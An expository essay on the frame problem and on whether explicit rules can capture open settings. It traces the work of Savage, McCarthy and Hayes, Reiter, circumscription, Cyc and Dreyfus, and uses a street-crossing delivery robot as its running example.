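# Whether explicit knowledge can capture open real-world settings for intelligent systems

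## The question and the terms it needs

Any intelligent system that acts in the world, whether a person, an animal or a machine, has to work out which facts about its situation matter for what it does next. Since the late 1960s, artificial intelligence researchers and philosophers have disagreed about how much of this a system can do using explicit statements. One side holds that designers can write down enough of what a system needs to know as sentences or rules, while the other holds that any description of an ordinary setting, such as a street or a kitchen, leaves something out. Safety engineers have since faced the same question when deciding whether a machine may operate in such settings.

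### The delivery robot

Suppose a robot that delivers parcels along pavements has to cross a street. Its designers give it one rule: if the light is green and the crossing is clear, go.

The first half of the rule is fairly easy to apply, because a traffic light has only a few states and a camera can tell them apart. "Clear" is harder to define. At first it means that no vehicle is on the crossing. Then a storm brings a power cable down across the stripes. The cable is thin, dark and much more dangerous than a parked van, so the designers add a condition about objects on the ground. Next, a child on the far kerb lets go of her father's hand and stares at a ball in the road. Nothing is on the crossing yet, but it would be a mistake to call it clear, so the condition now has to cover things that are about to happen. Then a police officer stands in the junction and waves traffic through against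 the signal. The robot should wait, even though the light is green and the crossing is empty. The designers can write a clause for the officer, but they will then want others for a man in a high-visibility vest who is not an officer and for an officer who is waving to a friend.

Minsky (1974) considered nearly the same case in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, a well-known early paper on how machines might store common sense. His example was the instruction to "not cross the road if a car is coming". He pointed out that a system cannot wait for proof that no car is coming, because there usually is no such proof, and that adding true facts about speeds, blind driveways and racing cars only makes proof less practical. He then imagined the system reading in a physics book that intense fields perturb light rays, and asked whether it should now fear that a mad scientist has built an invisible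 car. The fact about light is true and bears very faintly on whether the road is clear, but the system has no reason to ignore it.

### Knowledge, representation and settings

Propositional knowledge is knowledge that something is the case, such as that the light is green or that power cables can kill. A declarative sentence can state it. Philosophers contrast it with know-how, such as knowing how to swim or how to get across a busy road. The modern debate goes back to Gilbert Ryle, who held in 1949 that the two differ in kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates the difference with a swimming instructor who points at someone in the pool and truthfully tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil now knows a true proposition about how to swim, but may still be unable to swim. Some philosophers still argue that know-how is propositional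 knowledge held in a distinctively practical way. One of them, Pavese, models this practical way on a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the system can already carry out.

We can ask about the robot without settling that dispute, because its designers want something narrower, which is explicit representation. This is knowledge stored as sentences or rules that a person can read and a program can reason from. Even if a swimmer's know-how turns out to be knowledge of a proposition, her teacher cannot write it on a card for a beginner. A machine might also steer round every fallen cable in the city without containing a readable sentence about cables.

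An open context is a setting, such as public roads, that cannot be fully described and in which new features and interactions keep appearing. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019), a paper by engineers at the car-parts maker Bosch, describes such a setting as having infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, so no formally complete account of it exists. The setting also changes, so something no developer has met can appear after the product is on sale. For example, a careful inventory of everything on city pavements in 2010 would not have included rental electric scooters.

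A stable domain is a bounded set of conditions in which observed regularities have held and its designers expect them to continue. A fenced depot where the only traffic is the company's own vans, driving slowly, is a plausible example. The definition combines a record with an expectation, and only the record can be checked today. A stable domain can also lie inside an open context, as a quiet cul-de-sac in a city may, so the two are not simply opposites.

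### Savage's small worlds

*Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) gives the best early account of how to isolate a manageable problem from a world too complex to handle whole. It builds a theory of rational choice from states of the world, acts and consequences, where an act is formally a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. There are two states (good, rotten) and three acts (break the egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, throw it away). Together they give six consequences, and the problem is fully specified. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, Savage includes the answer in each state, which makes four states.

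Savage used two proverbs to explain why a decision problem can't keep expanding until it includes everything. "Look before you leap", carried to its logical extreme, would have a person survey every possible policy for the rest of her life, against every state the world might be in, and pick one now. He called this "utterly ridiculous" because nothing humanly possible even resembles the task, and he thought that even planning a picnic or a game of chess this way was beyond anyone. He took the opposing proverb, "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", to mean artificially confining attention to a world small enough that one can look before leaping there. The omelet is a small world. Savage called the whole from which it is cut the grand world, and later writers mostly call it a large world. *Making decisions in large worlds* turns the proverbs into a test. A world is small if it is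 always feasible to look before leaping, and large if it has some bridges that nobody can cross before coming to them.

Savage wrote that he could not formulate criteria for choosing the right small world. He thought the choice might rest on judgment and experience, and he doubted that complete and sharply defined principles for it were possible, though he added that everyone has much practice at it and that people largely agree. His theory applies only after someone has decided which details to include, such as the freshness of the egg, and which to leave out, such as the weather.

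Later in the book he put part of the difficulty into mathematics. A small world groups the states of the grand world together and treats each group as a single state. "Crossing clear" is one state for the robot, though it covers countless different streets. Consequences are coarse in the same way. "Parcel on time" sounds like a definite outcome, but its worth depends on details that the small world leaves out. Savage showed that a person's choices inside a small world can be perfectly consistent with one another while the probabilities they reveal are not the ones she holds about the grand world. Let P be her probabilities for the grand world, and take two small-world consequences, g (the parcel is late) and h (the parcel is on time). Her choices inside the small world then reveal, for an event B, the probability

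Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

where E is the average value under P. Q agrees with P only if the advantage of h over g is, on average, the same whether or not B happens.

Suppose the crossing is clear half the time. Punctuality is worth 3 units when it is clear and only 1 when it is blocked, because blockages tend to coincide with street fairs, when the customers are out anyway. The average advantage is 2, so Q(clear) = 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75. The choices are all consistent with one another, but the probability is 50% too high. Savage felt there was little risk in practice of being misled by such a small world, but he found no usable criterion for ruling it out and called that "ground for caution".

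Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains why Savage kept his theory to small worlds. The axioms require only that decisions be consistent with each other, not that they be accurate. People reach consistency by testing their gut feelings against every piece of information they might later receive and revising until nothing clashes, which they can do only where they can examine every contingency in advance. Binmore counts any game as a small world almost by definition, which seems odd given Savage's remark about chess. But there are two reasons it can be impossible to plan for every contingency. In chess, the rules fix all the possible positions, but there are too many to examine. In an open context, such as a street, nobody can list the possibilities in advance, and a faster computer would not help. Binmore's own example of this second kind of large world is science,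 where nobody can guess which possibilities future researchers will think reasonable.

### Three uses of "frame"

The word "frame" has three meanings in this literature, and they are easy to mix up.

A frame axiom is a logical formula that states what an action does not change, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains. For the robot, one such axiom would state that driving across the street does not change the address on the parcel. A program that reasons in classical logic cannot conclude this, obvious as it is, unless its premises support it. The technical frame problem is how to get such conclusions without writing a formula for everything that each action leaves unchanged.

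Minsky's frame is a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as being in a certain kind of living room or going to a child's birthday party. Its top levels are fixed and hold what is always true of the situation. Its lower levels have slots for particular facts, and a slot normally starts with a default value that better information can replace. A street-crossing frame might have slots for the signal, the surface, the vehicles and the people, with "dry asphalt" as the default surface until the sensors detect ice. If the facts do not fit the frame, a retrieval network supplies another one, perhaps "crossing under police control".

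To frame a situation is to settle which of its features matter for the task at hand, before or while acting. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) describes this as turning an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one. Choosing one of Savage's small worlds is an example of framing. The relevance problem is how a finite agent manages to frame a situation without first examining everything that does not matter. The same street can call for different framings for different tasks. A van at the kerb is an obstacle for a robot that has to get past it, but the destination for a robot with a parcel for the driver. A robot could have all the frame axioms it needs and a good library of Minsky's frames, and still frame the junction badly by treating the police officer as one more pedestrian.

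### Completeness, competence and safety

The statement that explicit knowledge cannot capture the world can mean three things. The completeness claim is that no finite set of statements fully describes an open context. The competence claim is that a system without such a complete description cannot act well there. The safety claim is that nobody can operate such a system safely there. People often argue only for the first claim and then treat all three as established.

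Even if the completeness claim is true of the robot's street, concluding that the robot crosses badly takes two further premises: that the things missing from its list come up often enough to matter, and that the robot has no other way of coping with them. Either could be false. On most days there is no cable and no officer. The robot might also brake for any object of unfamiliar shape, or training on many recorded crossings might have shaped its behaviour in ways that no rule describes. Minsky mentioned a cruder method, in which a program written in PLANNER, a programming language of the time, could make a limited attempt to prove that a car was coming and go if the attempt failed. Such a program may act well without ever establishing that the road is clear. Human pedestrians have no complete list either, but they may be relying on abilities that the machines lack, so it would be rash to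 conclude much about machines from them.

A robot with the same incomplete list may be safe if the company limits it to one crossing on a quiet road, at walking pace, and it stays on the kerb and calls a human operator whenever its camera detects something its software cannot classify. It may also be close to useless if it calls for help at every stray carrier bag. Conversely, a robot can be useful but unsafe. One that makes 200 crossings a day and misjudges one in 10,000 is right 99.99 per cent of the time and makes a mistake about every fifty days. That is good enough for delivering parcels, but its safety on the street depends on what the mistakes are.

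None of this proves that the cautious robot is safe. If the camera misses the cable, the robot doesn't call the operator, and stopping is harmless only while it is still on the kerb. But anyone who makes the safety claim has to argue for it separately, based on how often unlisted things turn up, how much harm they do, and whether anyone can notice them in time.

Poddey and his co-authors mark this separation with two terms. They call a system "perfectly valid" if it carries no risk and "valid" if it carries no unreasonable risk. They hold that no complex system in an open context will ever be perfectly valid, and they think developers should aim for valid ones. By the same reasoning, a model of the street can never be complete and correct in every respect, only complete and correct enough for a certain purpose in a given context. Society has to decide how much risk is unreasonable, and Poddey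 and his co-authors call this a moving target.

The parties to the debate take different positions on the three claims. In logic-based AI, McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program with a general representation of the world that would decide what to do by inferring in a formal language that a strategy will achieve its goal. Their approach requires explicit statements to be enough for acting well, so it must reject the competence claim but need not dispute the completeness claim. The philosophical critics accept the completeness claim and defend the competence claim against systems built on explicit statements. The best known is Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that rules cannot fix what is relevant. Jaeger and colleagues extend the competence claim to every algorithm, including those that learn. Minsky fits neither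 camp well, because he doubted that many small, independently true propositions could represent ordinary knowledge but proposed another explicit structure in their place. Safety engineers such as those at Bosch accept the completeness claim and ask whether the remaining risk is tolerable, often for a system confined to an operational design domain, meaning the stated roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was built for.

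## The case that enough of the world can be stated explicitly

*Programs with Common Sense* (1959), by John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was the first detailed proposal for a machine that would act on explicitly stated knowledge. Programmers at the time built knowledge into a program's procedures, so changing its behavior meant rewriting it. McCarthy's proposed program, the Advice Taker, would hold its knowledge as sentences in a logical language, and a user could improve it by adding new sentences. In McCarthy's example, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program has sentences stating that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, that one can walk around a home and that one can drive around a county. From these it deduces that he should walk to the car and drive to the airport.

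In the discussion that followed, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that this conclusion could not really follow from those premises. A taxi might be cheaper, or the man could cancel his flight. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wrote their 1969 paper partly as a reply to him.

McCarthy and Hayes split intelligence into an epistemological part, which represents the world so that the solution to a problem follows from the facts represented, and a heuristic part, which finds the solution. Their paper dealt only with representation, and to isolate it they imagined a "Missouri program" with the motto "Show me". The program does no searching. A person gives it a step-by-step proof that some strategy will reach a goal, and it checks the steps and acts if the proof is valid. A faster search will not help if nobody can state the facts that such a proof needs.

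They defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant, and wrote that "we shall never completely describe a situation". A program would have only some facts about a situation, but they thought some facts were often enough. In their example, a Mr. Smith has an offer of $250 for his car. The situation in which he accepts is not fully defined, since nothing determines his mood or how quickly he would walk back to his office. He can still work out enough about it to turn the offer down.

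This position is stronger than the one critics sometimes attack, and it has advantages. A sentence such as "the car is at home" can help with a trip to the airport, an insurance form or the search for a lost umbrella, though whoever wrote it had none of these in mind. People can also read it. McCarthy and Hayes thought that breeding intelligent programs by simulated natural selection might work, but they called it dangerous because designers who could not explain their program's intelligence might lose control of it. They acknowledged that their own approach was a bet. They wrote that people might only think they use facts, and that ordinary language cannot express what a person knows about how to recognize a particular face.

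### Describing actions in logic

Their notation, the situation calculus, uses first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", to describe change. Most later versions treat a situation as a history of actions rather than a state of the universe. Brachman and Levesque (2003), in their textbook *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, write S₀ for the initial situation, before anything has happened, and do(a, s) for the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. A fluent is anything whose truth or value can differ between situations, such as whether the robot is carrying the parcel.

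A precondition axiom states when an action is possible. In the textbook, a robot can pick up an object if and only if it is holding nothing, the object is not too heavy and the robot is next to it. An effect axiom states what an action changes. For the delivery robot, three of them might be:

Carrying(x, do(pickup(x), s))

¬Carrying(x, do(drop(x), s))

Fragile(x) → Broken(x, do(drop(x), s))

After the robot picks up an object, it is carrying that object. If the robot then drops the object, it is no longer carrying it, and a fragile object breaks.

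If the robot now picks up the parcel and drives across the street, these axioms don't settle whether it is still carrying the parcel, because none of them covers driving. McCarthy and Hayes had the same problem with an example in which a person looks up a number in the telephone book and then dials it. They could not prove that the call would go through, because their premises did not rule out that the caller had lost the telephone while reading the book. They added a premise that looking up a number leaves the telephone where it was, and admitted that this fix was ad hoc.

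The number of patches grows quickly. If the robot's designers have 100 actions and 50 fluents, by McCarthy and Hayes's count they may need 5,000 frame axioms, one for each pairing. Later textbooks double this, with one axiom for a true fluent staying true and another for a false fluent staying false. The worst case is then 2 × 100 × 50 = 10,000 axioms. Somebody has to think of every one and the program has to reason with them all, though nearly all are as trivial as "ringing the doorbell does not break the parcel".

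### Reiter's solution

In 1991 Ray Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, built on others' work to show how to eliminate nearly all of this within ordinary logic. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* credits Andrew Haas with a 1987 proposal to state which actions a given change requires, instead of listing everything each action leaves unchanged. One of its axioms is that if a robot stops holding an object between one situation and the next, the robot put it down. It follows that the robot keeps hold of the parcel while driving, ringing and waiting.

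Reiter found a way to produce such axioms mechanically from the effect axioms. Take one fluent, F. Gather every condition under which some action makes it true into a single formula, γ⁺(a, s), and every condition under which some action makes it false into another, γ⁻(a, s). Then assume that both lists are complete, so that if F was false and has become true, γ⁺ must have held, and if F was true and has become false, γ⁻ must have held. Provided that no action makes F both true and false, and that actions with different names are different actions, everything combines into one statement, the successor state axiom:

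F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

The sign ≡ means "if and only if", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". F is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. For carrying the parcel, if picking up and dropping are the only actions that matter, this becomes:

Carrying(x, do(a, s)) ≡ a = pickup(x) ∨ (Carrying(x, s) ∧ a ≠ drop(x))

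When the robot picks up the parcel, the left-hand option makes Carrying true. When it then drives across the street, the left-hand option fails because driving is not picking up. The right-hand option holds because the robot was already carrying the parcel and driving is not dropping, so Carrying stays true. When the robot drops the parcel on the doorstep, both options fail and Carrying becomes false. The designers did not have to mention driving in this axiom, and they can leave it unchanged if they add a hundred-and-first action that has nothing to do with parcels.

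Conditions are just as easy to state. In Brachman and Levesque's example, an object is broken after an action if and only if the action was dropping it and it is fragile, or the action was exploding a bomb next to it, or it was already broken and the action was something other than repairing it.

Fifty successor state axioms, one for each fluent, therefore replace both the 10,000 frame axioms and the effect axioms. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, gives the total as one axiom per fluent plus one precondition axiom per action, which comes to 150 here. That total omits the axioms stating that differently named actions are different. With 100 actions there are 4,950 pairs of names, so the reduction is smaller on a strict count, but those axioms need no thought, and a program that can compare two names does not have to store them. The 50 successor state axioms are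 also short, because few actions affect any one fluent. If three do on average, the designers have to think about 150 combinations of action and fluent and can ignore the other 4,850.

Soutchanski adds that Reiter's method solves the frame problem "sometimes". It covers actions that happen one at a time, take no time and have a definite outcome. It does not cover tossing a coin, because the effect is heads or tails and neither list can hold an "or" of that kind. Indirect effects are even harder to handle. When the robot crosses the street, so do the parcel and the wedding ring inside it. The designers must identify these effects themselves and write them into the axiom for location.

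In *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, Thielscher (1999) accepts that successor state axioms settle how to represent unchanged facts, but not how to infer them efficiently. If an action changes two of 50 fluents, a program that keeps its full state up to date may have to apply 48 axioms just to confirm that the other 48 have not changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most symbolic programs avoid this with what Yale researcher Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, in which they update only the stored facts that an action changes.

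### What the solution assumes

The important step in Reiter's method is assuming that the lists are complete. Suppose a passer-by takes the parcel from the robot's tray while the robot waits at the kerb, and nobody tells it. The robot has picked up the parcel and has not dropped it, so the axiom entails that it is still carrying the parcel. Brachman and Levesque list this among the limits of the basic calculus, which does not allow for unobserved actions by others. The designers can add theft to γ⁻ and fit a weight sensor to the tray, but the axiom will still be wrong if the parcel is lost in a way they did not list, such as a strap breaking.

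Assuming that whatever is not listed does not happen works best in bounded domains, such as a locked depot where one machine handles the parcels and the engineers know everything it can do to them. On a pavement, the assumption is a guess. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* defends such assumptions by comparing them with the claim that a man who falls unimpeded from the top of a skyscraper to the pavement will die. We usually treat his death as something we can deduce, though a determined sceptic could imagine an exception. On this view, the claim that only a few kinds of event separate a robot from its parcel is no worse than the other causal generalizations that everybody relies on.

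That seems right about the logic, but it helps less with the engineering. A designer needs to know how often the exceptions occur, and the axiom doesn't include that. An axiom could be wrong once in a million deliveries or every Friday night, and its wording would be the same.

### The rowboat and the sea monster

Preconditions raise a similar difficulty, which McCarthy called the qualification problem. His example was crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. A designer can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another. McCarthy and Hayes had earlier given the example of a telephone call. The page with the number may be missing, someone may have inked the number out, the phone system may be down, or the person at the other end may have fallen ill. Reiter's method does not address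 this problem. Soutchanski ignores the "minor" qualifications and assumes that the designers have stated every precondition, which is sensible in a tutorial but risky for a system operating on a street.

McCarthy (1980), in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, explained the difficulty with a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. AI researchers usually describe each stage by three digits, for the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the task is to get from 331 to 000, which takes eleven crossings. McCarthy then imagined someone who proposes walking half a mile upstream and using the bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. If told that bridges are excluded, he suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. When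 told the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

McCarthy wanted a program to get from the ordinary description of the puzzle to the three digits by the same kind of common sense that people use. People do not need to be told that there is no other way across and that nothing is wrong with the boat, so he did not want to add those statements to the puzzle. In Savage's terms, the three digits are a small world, and McCarthy was looking for a formal rule that would isolate it from a large one. Savage had doubted that anyone could state sharp principles for doing so.

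Classical logic cannot supply the rule because it is monotonic. If a conclusion follows from some set of facts, it also follows from those facts plus any others, since the original proof still holds. McCarthy pointed out in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, a companion section of the same 1980 paper, that no extra axiom can change this. If a program can prove from the puzzle that the boat will get everyone across, it can still prove this after the leak is added to its facts.

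McCarthy's answer was circumscription, a rule for jumping to the conclusion that the stated facts are all the relevant ones. Circumscribing a property means assuming that the only things that have it are those that must have it, given the program's facts. For example, a program may contain the sentence that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. If "things that prevent it" is circumscribed and the facts don't require any such things to exist, the program conjectures that there are none. If the leak is then added to the facts, the program no longer makes that conjecture. The designers can therefore write one general exception clause instead of listing every possible problem with oars, rowlocks or monsters. McCarthy acknowledged that the logic must then treat "something wrong with the boat" as a kind of thing that exists.

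In response to the suggestion that a sea monster is simply improbable, McCarthy argued that people settle on the normal reading before any monster occurs to them, so they have not even listed the possibilities to which they would assign probabilities. This counts against the view that probability alone can deal with an open setting, because a possibility must be listed before it can be assigned a probability.

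McCarthy called circumscription a rule of inference in puzzles and a rule of conjecture in life. In a puzzle, by convention, whatever is not mentioned is not there, so the conclusion is safe. If six such people walked up to you on a riverbank, you would treat the same conclusion only as a hypothesis. McCarthy suggested that a cautious program might look for further facts before carrying out its plan. The delivery robot needs this caution because, if its camera has missed the fallen cable, circumscription will give it the conjecture that nothing blocks the crossing.

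### The Yale shooting problem

For a few years researchers expected circumscription to solve the frame problem too. They would write one general axiom, that facts persist through events unless something abnormal happens, and then circumscribe abnormality, so that the program would assume as little of it as the facts allow. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this on a short story, and a revised version in 1987 became the standard reference. A man is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots him. Loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting a man with a loaded gun kills him. His death counts as abnormal because his being alive fails to persist. Everything else should persist, so the man should end up dead.

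The logic did not produce this result. In one consistent story with a single abnormality, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the shot kills the man. In another, also with a single abnormality, the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait, so the shot does nothing and the man lives. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both stories count as minimal. Circumscription allows only conclusions that are true in every minimal story, and the man dies in just one of them.

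Hanks and McDermott argued that the fault was not specific to circumscription, since two rival logics for default reasoning gave the same result. They showed that we reach the intended story by working forward in time and assuming at each step that things are normal unless the axioms forbid it. The logics did not apply this assumption in time order, so they also allowed a story in which an abnormal event in the middle prevents the death at the end.

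The paper set off a flurry of responses, as Baker and Ginsberg put it in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*. Their own response was that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about. Reiter's later axioms also give the right answer. The designers declare in advance a complete list of what affects whether the gun is loaded, and if loading is the only thing on it, waiting cannot unload the gun.

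Murray Shanahan, who worked on the frame problem and wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on it, judges the technical problem "more-or-less solved". Lecture slides from York University contain a narrower claim, that the representational problem is solved where actions are deterministic. Citing the 10,000 axioms as proof that logic cannot handle change is about 35 years out of date. But the solution only lets a program infer what follows once its designers have chosen the actions, the fluents and the causes of change. Shanahan thinks the wider question of how a system works out what is relevant is still open.

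McDermott was more pessimistic. He had helped build this branch of logic, but in *A critique of pure reason* (1987) he turned against the project of writing down common sense as axioms, which Hayes had promoted in a 1978 manifesto. He concluded that the project had wrongly assumed that most everyday reasoning is deduction, or close to it.

### McCarthy on contexts

In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), McCarthy granted that whenever someone writes an axiom, a critic can find a wider context in which it fails. Even with "the book is on the table", a critic can question what may lie between the book and the table, or how much gravity a spacecraft needs before the word "on" applies. McCarthy responded by making context part of the logic. In *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993), he wrote ist(c, p) to mean that the proposition p is true in the context c, and he let programs reason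 about contexts as they reason about other objects. Further axioms, which he called lifting rules, state how something true in one context bears on another.

This loosens Reiter's assumption without dropping it. The robot's designers could assert, in the context of the depot, that only pickup and drop affect carrying, without lifting that claim to the context of the street. A program that detects a theft could leave its old context, treat "nobody else touches the parcels" as an assumption of that context, and give it up. In the plain situation calculus, such an assumption is part of the axioms, and the program cannot refer to it.

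McCarthy made two concessions. First, some contexts, like situations, are rich, which means that nobody can describe them completely. A conversation is one example, because we cannot list everything its participants take for granted. Contexts that belong to a small, deliberately limited theory are poor and can be described completely. Second, any statement about a context is itself made within another context, and there is no outermost one. He considered this regress harmless because a program can always work in its current context and step outside it when it needs to. The critics' own argument about a regress of relevance starts from the question of whether the program can tell when it needs to.

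### Cyc

The largest test of this idea is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and later ran at his own company, Cycorp. Lenat wanted to write down what encyclopedias leave out because every reader already knows it, such as the fact that people cannot be in two places at once. He expected that once the system contained enough of this knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading.

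Lenat reported in *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* (1995) that Cyc had taken about 100 person-years of work and held roughly 100,000 general concepts and a million hand-written axioms. Yuxi Liu's critical history, *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), puts the totals after four decades at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is under $7 per assertion, so the cost of adding each fact was not the obstacle.

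Cyc was also the biggest test of contexts. Its builders divided the knowledge base into "microtheories", each with its own assumptions, so that Dracula can be a vampire in one while vampires do not exist in another. The system had commercial uses, mostly in specialized fields. At the Cleveland Clinic, for example, it helped medical researchers turn English questions into formal searches of patient records. But it never became able to learn the rest of common sense on its own by reading.

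Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus assessed the approach in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), published the year Lenat died. They still held that explicit knowledge has an advantage over language models, because a person can follow each step of an argument and check where each premise came from. They acknowledged that a logic expressive enough for anything we can say in English makes inference much too slow, though they thought Cyc had found ways around this. They concluded that any trustworthy general AI would need to combine explicit knowledge with language models. This was a considerable change of plan for Lenat, who had started out expecting hand-written knowledge to prepare the way for learning, but he still thought explicit knowledge was necessary.

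Liu reads Cyc's record as a plain failure of the attempt to reach general intelligence by scaling up symbolic logic. Outsiders have had too little evidence to be quite so definite. Ernest Davis and Marcus complained in a 2015 survey of common-sense reasoning that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could and could not do. One company's project, much of it proprietary, cannot prove that the task is impossible. But people who defend an incomplete knowledge base usually say that it needs more facts, and since Cyc already has 30 million, those who defend it this way should estimate how many more it needs.

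## The argument that relevance cannot be written down as rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued against rule-based AI for more than forty years, thought that no number of facts would give a machine common sense. He taught at MIT in the 1960s, while Minsky was building up AI research there. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalled that Minsky had expected a few million facts about objects and their functions to be enough. Dreyfus thought the real problem was picking out the facts that matter in a given situation, not storing them. Adding facts gives the program more to sort through.

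### The regress of contexts

Dreyfus made the argument at length in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). It has five premises and a conclusion:

1. What a fact means for action depends on the situation.
2. A program that runs on explicit rules can recognize the situation only from further facts.
3. What those facts mean depends on a wider situation, which the program must recognize in the same way.
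4. A finite program cannot complete this series.
5. People nevertheless act sensibly in ordinary situations.
6. Therefore people do not act by explicit rules alone.

If the first four premises are true, they also rule out a machine that has nothing except explicit rules.

Michael Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008) quotes Dreyfus's example of a program that has to decide whether two dots in a picture are eyes. They are eyes if they belong to a face. To find the face, the program has to distinguish hair and outline from shadows and highlights, and for that it has to identify what sort of scene the picture shows. In a domestic scene it should pick out the people, and in a weather picture the clouds. But it also has to recognize the domestic scene from its features, and it can determine which features to use only from a still broader context.

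The delivery robot has the same problem recognising the police officer. Its designers can make it check for a uniform, but a uniform is good evidence on an ordinary street and poor evidence outside a theatre where actors from a police drama are smoking. If the designers added a rule about theatres, that rule would need its own conditions.

Dreyfus used the regress against Minsky's frames. A set of frames is not in a situation, so the program needs a frame for recognizing which situation it faces, and another for recognizing when to use that one. Minsky's retrieval network, which replaces a frame when the facts do not fit it, doesn't obviously help. Neither the officer nor a carrier bag blowing over the crossing fits the street-crossing frame, so the program still needs a way to tell that only the officer is a reason to change frames.

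Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky, had already attacked an earlier version of the argument. In papers from the mid-1960s, Dreyfus had argued that the meaning of each word depends on the context and the context depends on the words, so a computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, answered with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, but a schoolchild can work out that x is 100 and y is 1. Papert also pointed to recursive definitions, which define a thing partly in terms of itself. For example, the factorial of n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1. He also cited a working program by Adolfo Guzman that divided a line drawing into solid objects by combining many local clues, such as places where one edge runs into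 another, each of them ambiguous alone. Papert complained that Dreyfus kept treating his own failure to think of a procedure as evidence that none existed.

Papert was right that if a program can work out the parts and the whole together, it doesn't need to finish recognizing the context before it starts on the facts. But in his examples, someone has already written down both equations and listed the unknowns, and the factorial stops because the programmer has given its value at zero. A street does not supply this information, and the equivalent of the zero value for relevance would be a fact that means the same thing in every situation. There are some good candidates, such as "something is pressing on the front bumper", which nearly always means stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a researcher in the classical tradition can expect the regress to end in such facts. That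 is a sensible expectation in a locked depot. On a street, the designers would need enough of these facts to fix the meaning of all the others. Dreyfus's argument doesn't prove that they could never find them, and it depends on a further claim about what facts are like.

In his 1972 book, Dreyfus argued that people avoid the regress because they are always already in some situation and recognize the next one as a continuation or modification of it. A program can also keep a running record of its situation, so this does not separate people from machines as cleanly as he wanted. Still, the designers would have to write the rules for which changes end one situation and begin another.

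### Facts that carry their meaning with them

According to this argument, facts have no fixed significance apart from a context. Dreyfus thought AI researchers had unknowingly inherited the opposite view from philosophy. He called it the ontological assumption, which is that the world consists of independent facts, each meaningful by itself and able to be true or false regardless of the others. If so, a programmer can enter facts one at a time and add up the results.

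*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1988 paper by the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, traces this idea back to Descartes, who assumed that all understanding consists of combining simple elements, and Hobbes, who said that reasoning is reckoning. Leibniz hoped for an alphabet of human thoughts. He also believed that the unwritten tricks of every trade were just more theory that someone could write down. The purest version of the idea is in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, which defines the world as the totality of facts and analyses those into atomic facts.

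Wittgenstein later gave this up. He asked what the simple parts of a chair are and concluded that the question has no answer until we know why someone is asking. They might be the legs and seat for a person assembling it, or the molecules for a chemist. Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher on whom Dreyfus relied most, made a similar point about tools. If a programmer records that something is a hammer and then adds that its function is hammering, this still leaves out how hammers relate to nails, what people build with them, and the skill of using one. The added fact needs a context as much as the first did. Likewise, the delivery robot's database may record that a kerb separates road from pavement, but the kerb is also a safe place to wait, a step that can tip the robot over, and somewhere for a tired child to sit.

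Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, had already tried the experiment. He spent some twenty-five years spelling out what a person must take for granted to experience an everyday object, using a structure much like Minsky's frames. He kept having to include more of the everyday world, and at seventy-five he called the work an "infinite task" and himself a perpetual beginner. This is suggestive but weak evidence about AI, since Husserl worked without a computer or staff. Lenat's Cyc project had both, and its record fits the Dreyfuses' forecast better than it fits Lenat's, though it doesn't prove the Dreyfuses right.

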